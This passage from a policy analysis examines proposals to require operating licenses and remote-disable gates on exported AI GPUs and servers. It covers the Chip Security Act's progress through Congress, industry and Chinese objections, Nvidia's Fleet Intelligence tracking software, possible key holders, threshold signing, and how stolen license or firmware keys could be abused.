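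Reuters reported that the boot lock would be harder to build than location checks, but Foster thought it was time to discuss both with chip and module makers. For a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Tim Fist, who co-wrote one of the 2024 reports on offline licensing, told Reuters that these checks would identify the country a chip was in.

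Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) later that month, with Foster as a cosponsor. The bill contained the location checks but not the boot lock. Instead, it would have required the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If Commerce found a suitable method, the department would have had to mandate that method within two years, so the bill could have led to a mandatory off-switch without another vote in Congress.

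### What the House committee passed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Under the bill's main requirement, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Commerce would have to ensure within a year that exported AI chips had a security mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted them.

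The mechanism that the Chip Security Act would require doesn't have to be electronic. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the committee's version of the bill, lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities, none of which turns anything off. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged committee members to vote for the bill, describes a clause ensuring that the required mechanisms don't affect how chips function.

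In June, Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the House defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment differs from the 2025 bill in several ways that matter for a license gate.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on the product before export | Some reliable way to show that nobody has diverted the product |
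| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Study of ways to change how illicit chips function | Yes | Removed |
| If a study finds a useful extra mechanism | Commerce must require it | Commerce may require it |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Nothing directs Commerce to require one |

The kill-switch clause is weaker than a ban, because it only rules out reading the act as an instruction to require kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics, overstates the clause when it says the act "explicitly forbids" them. Another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, and Commerce could still study any method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. To require a license gate, Commerce would have to find the authority in another law, and companies would probably challenge the requirement in court.

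Rehman calculates that Commerce might not require a stronger mechanism until about four years after the act passed, or late 2030 if Congress passed it this month.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to require ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process export applications and prepare reports. A license authority would need a far larger staff, since filling one position around the clock takes about five people.

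### The defense bill and Foster's next proposal

The House passed its annual defense bill on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Supporters of the Chip Security Act want it included in the final bill because Congress passes a defense bill almost every year.

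They hadn't secured that by early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing a Politico report of 3 December, says the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Committee members want those bills in the year-end package. Political Wire doesn't name them, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version.

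Foster has returned to the idea of a license check. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review, published on 12 November. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require owners to have a license to run advanced GPUs. A GPU without a valid license would not be allowed to "connect."

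How closely the rule would resemble a boot gate depends on what "connect" means. If a GPU needed a license only to join a network, the owner could still run it in an isolated server. If the server needed a license to start, the rule would be much closer to a boot gate. Neither account of the interview mentions BMCs, and the bill doesn't exist yet. The Chip Security Act, which would require much less, took ten months to go from introduction to its first committee vote.

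### Industry objections and supporters' replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives were more positive in private and told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put that in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. They were also discussing how to locate chips, which is easier than preventing them from starting.

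The security objection is more serious for a license gate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that mandatory mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities in the chips, and it read the study in the 2025 bill as covering both deliberate slowdowns and kill switches. CSIS, a Washington think tank, was less alarmed in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, noting that the bill avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches and left performance throttling for later study.

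Nvidia's public position in 2025 was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the act's supporters don't want those things either. That is a good answer for a bill about location, but Foster couldn't use it to defend operating licenses, because a license gate is a kind of kill switch. Its supporters would have to argue that the benefits justify having one.

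The best argument for technical enforcement is that current enforcement misses a lot of smuggling. FDD Action cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. It argues that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can't keep up without technical help. Nvidia disputes the scale of the problem. It told MIT Technology Review in October that the known diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

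### China's complaint about remote disabling

In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They cited unnamed US AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). They also cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking. The regulators didn't prove that the H20 had an off-switch, and Nvidia denies building off-switches.

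The complaint shows how a foreign government might treat hardware that did have an off-switch. If the United States controlled the switch, Beijing would have a much stronger reason to keep such hardware out of China, which brought Nvidia $17 billion, or 13% of its sales, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Other governments could reasonably worry too. A friendly country that ran its tax system or hospitals on licensed servers would have to consider whether the United States might shut them down in a trade dispute.

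### Fleet Intelligence can find a GPU but not stop it

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as six of the 2,048-server example clusters would hold. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* notes that Nvidia made the announcement days before its chief executive was due to face questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China.

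Fleet Intelligence can identify and locate a GPU, but it doesn't switch the GPU off. If it showed that a GPU was in the wrong country, the GPU would keep working while Nvidia or BIS decided what to do. They might investigate, stop selling to the customer or prosecute someone. A smuggler could also stop running the software, and the missing reports would then be the only warning.

Still, a license authority would need much of the same information. To decide sensibly whose licenses to renew, it has to know which GPUs exist, who has them and roughly where they are. Nvidia is also imposing the requirement on its customers without waiting for Congress. It could impose a license check in the same way, though its statements against kill switches make that unlikely unless a government insists.

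### Four possible key holders

The chipmaker is the most obvious candidate to hold the keys if the check is in the GPU, because it already signs the GPU's firmware. But one company would then control the use of its products long after selling them. Its home government could order it to refuse licenses to a particular country. The company could also refuse licenses for commercial reasons, such as to block second-hand sales that compete with its new chips. A thief would need to break into only one company to get a key that works on most of the world's AI hardware.

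Server makers already sign the BMC firmware, so they could start soonest. If each used its own key, a stolen key would affect only one brand. But they would be enforcing licenses against their own customers and would lose sales by being strict. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee describes the indictment of three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, for allegedly conspiring to export about $510 million worth of servers with restricted Nvidia products to China. These are allegations against individuals, but they show why a regulator might not want a server maker to decide which of its own servers are legitimate. Some server makers also answer to more than one government. Lenovo, for instance, has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina and could receive conflicting orders.

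A single government has the legal authority to punish cheating, and its courts can review license refusals. It also has no sales to lose. The main danger is that an administration could use licenses for political ends, such as delaying them for a company that had criticized it or threatening to cut off an ally during a negotiation. Foreign buyers would have little protection, because the courts hearing their appeals would be part of the same government.

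Several governments or organizations could instead share the authority, so that none could issue a license alone. This would best suit a treaty, since each major party could have a say, but a shared authority would be slower to set up and could become deadlocked.

| Key holder | Who could coerce it | Effect of a stolen key | Likely misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Its home government, or a large customer | Forged licenses for all its chips | Blocking resale or rival customers |
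| Server maker | Any government where it does much business | Forged licenses for one brand | Going easy on good customers |
| One government | Its own political leaders | Forged licenses for every server it covers | Pressure on critics, companies or other countries |
| Several signing together | Enough members acting together | None until a thief has enough keys | A bloc refusing licenses to a rival |

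This comparison must also include whoever signs the BMC firmware, because new firmware can replace the license authority's public key. If a government held the license key and a server maker held the firmware key, an attacker could bypass the licensing by stealing either key or coercing either holder. Joint signing of licenses would add little protection unless new firmware also needed approval from more than one party.

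### How joint signing would work

Suppose five organizations each hold a key and the BMC accepts a license only if at least three have signed it. The BMC would store five public keys and count the valid signatures. (There are also methods that split one secret key into five shares, so that any three holders can produce a single ordinary signature. Those would work with a BMC that knows only one public key.)

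The number of signatures required determines who can grant a license and who can block one. If a license needs signatures from k of n holders, a thief has to steal k keys to forge one, and n − k + 1 holders have to refuse to sign before a license is blocked. The last column assumes that each holder's system is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge a license | Holders needed to block one | Time when nobody can get a license |
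|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | Almost none |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 5 minutes a year |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | About 18 days a year |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against forgery, but it lets any one member shut down everyone's servers by refusing to sign. Requiring three of five is a much better balance. If each key independently had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of three being stolen in the same year would be about 1 in 100,000. In practice the risk would be higher, because the holders might all use the same signing software, and one flaw in it could expose every key.

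Frequent check-ins would require automatic signing, because people can't approve 2,048 licenses an hour. The signing computers would work from a list of approved owners, and a thief who changed that list on three of them could get licenses without stealing any keys. The key holders could require people to approve changes to the list jointly, and let the computers sign routine renewals.

The internet's domain-name system protects its master key in a similar way. At least three of seven trusted people have to unlock the equipment that holds the key, and they use it a few times a year to approve the keys used for everyday signing. Both sites where they do this are in the United States, which would be unacceptable to some parties to an AI treaty. Key holders in different countries would need equipment in different countries too.

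Joint signing also can't settle a serious political dispute. If three of the five members left the treaty, the remaining two couldn't issue licenses, and every server would stop when its current license and grace period ran out. The members would have to agree in advance on what happens to the servers if the treaty collapses.

### What could someone do with a stolen key?

A thief with the license key could most easily use it to help servers run without the authority's approval. If the authority refused an owner a license, the owner could send the BMC's request to the thief and get back a forged license. The authority might not notice, since it would never see the request. It could make forgeries easier to catch by publishing a list of every license it issued. Inspectors could then compare that list with the licenses they found on servers.

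Stopping servers with the license key takes more work, but a thief could do it by exploiting the BMC's defense against reused licenses. Suppose the thief broke into the relay that carries requests from the 2,048-server cluster and answered every request with a forged license bearing the highest possible number. Each server would accept its forged license and run normally until it expired, but would reject every genuine renewal for having a lower number. With seven-day licenses, the whole cluster would stop about a week after the attack. A BMC could prevent this by accepting only the next number or one slightly above it.

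The firmware key is more dangerous, because an attacker who had it could sign an update that never turns on main power and install it on every BMC they could reach over the management network. If the update also raised the minimum firmware version that the BMC accepts, rollback protection would stop the owner from reinstalling the old firmware. Attackers have stolen firmware keys before. In 2023, attackers who had broken into the PC maker MSI leaked private keys, including some for Boot Guard, Intel's startup check.

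A forged refusal would have no immediate effect, because servers keep the licenses they already have. If an attacker made the authority refuse everyone, seven-day licenses with hourly check-ins would leave almost a week to notice and fix the problem. Regulators might want to add an instant cancellation message so they could stop a dangerous training run sooner. But anyone who could forge or order that message could stop every connected server within an hour. Designers should be reluctant to give up the delay that expiring licenses provide, because it helps protect against misuse.

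Replacing a stolen key could cause a shutdown. The thief could forge licenses for as long as the authority kept using the key, but if the authority stopped, every BMC would need a new public key before its current license expired. With seven-day licenses, operators would have one week to update all their servers, and the staged rollout described earlier takes two. Including a backup public key in the firmware from the start would avoid the rush, provided the authority stored the matching secret key somewhere else.

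### Whom would a rule bind?

The June amendment to the defense bill covers certain computers as well as AI chips, so it could apply to complete AI servers. A lawmaker could adapt its definitions to require a license gate. But the amendment exempts any product in the United States, and a gate rule with that exemption would not cover most of the largest American data centers.

Server brands are the easiest companies to regulate because there are relatively few large ones, they sign their own BMC firmware, and a government can make the gate a condition of exporting each server. The rule wouldn't cover GPUs sold separately, which a buyer could install in a server from a maker outside the government's reach.

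Those brands rely on even fewer suppliers. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes the BMC chips in many servers, and the American company AMI sells BMC firmware to many server makers. A rule binding these two companies would cover many brands at once, including small ones that a regulator might overlook. But the same BMC chips also go into non-AI servers, and ASPEED can't easily tell which chips will end up in a server with eight GPUs. AMI could add the gate only to its firmware for AI servers, but a server maker could then switch to OpenBMC, free firmware that anyone can compile without the gate.

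Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would need a separate rule because they design their own servers and write their own firmware. The June amendment mostly relies on trusting them. A company with headquarters in the United States could comply abroad by periodically attesting that it still had all its chips, as long as it kept secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. That trust may be reasonable for preventing smuggling, since a cloud company has little reason to smuggle its own GPUs. It would be much less reasonable for limiting large training runs, because hyperscalers are among the few companies able to carry them out. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need a locked chip whose firmware key the company didn't hold.

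The chipmaker has the most influence over these companies. Nvidia could refuse to sell GPUs to any server maker or cloud company that didn't install an approved gate. A government could get the same result by making this a condition of Nvidia's export licenses, which would be simpler than regulating each server brand.

### Would buyers choose hardware without a gate?

Given two equally good servers, almost any buyer would choose the one without a gate. A gate adds a way for the server to fail and gives someone else power over it, while most of the benefits go to other people. If only some server brands had to include one, customers would switch to other brands. Buyers might also keep old servers longer, pay more for second-hand ones or rent GPUs in a country with no gate rule.

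Switching to a different AI chip is much more expensive. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap will grow to seventeen times by 2027. Replacing the example cluster's 16,384 GPUs would take about 82,000 Huawei chips at five times, and about 279,000 at seventeen times, along with far more servers, networking and probably electricity. McGuire advocates tighter export controls, and his figures compare only the best chips, so the real penalty would vary with the job. Even so, a buyer training a frontier model would probably accept a gate rather than switch to much weaker chips.

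The Chinese government could require companies there to buy domestic chips even if those chips perform much worse, partly to avoid depending on hardware that a foreign party could turn off. Those purchases would also give Huawei more money to improve its chips.

Under the June amendment, Commerce would assess foreign chips every year and could waive the act's requirements if those requirements put too great a burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available. A similar waiver for a license gate would limit the damage to American chipmakers, but it would also give buyers who disliked the gate a reason to support foreign competitors until Commerce waived it.

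A government could also offer easier exports to buyers who accept a license gate. The 2025 bill suggested that chip security mechanisms might allow larger and faster shipments to more countries, and the June amendment calls for Commerce to recommend ways to relax export controls for products that have them. A neocloud in a country that currently can't buy many advanced GPUs might accept a license gate to get them, and would be more likely to if its own government held one of the keys.
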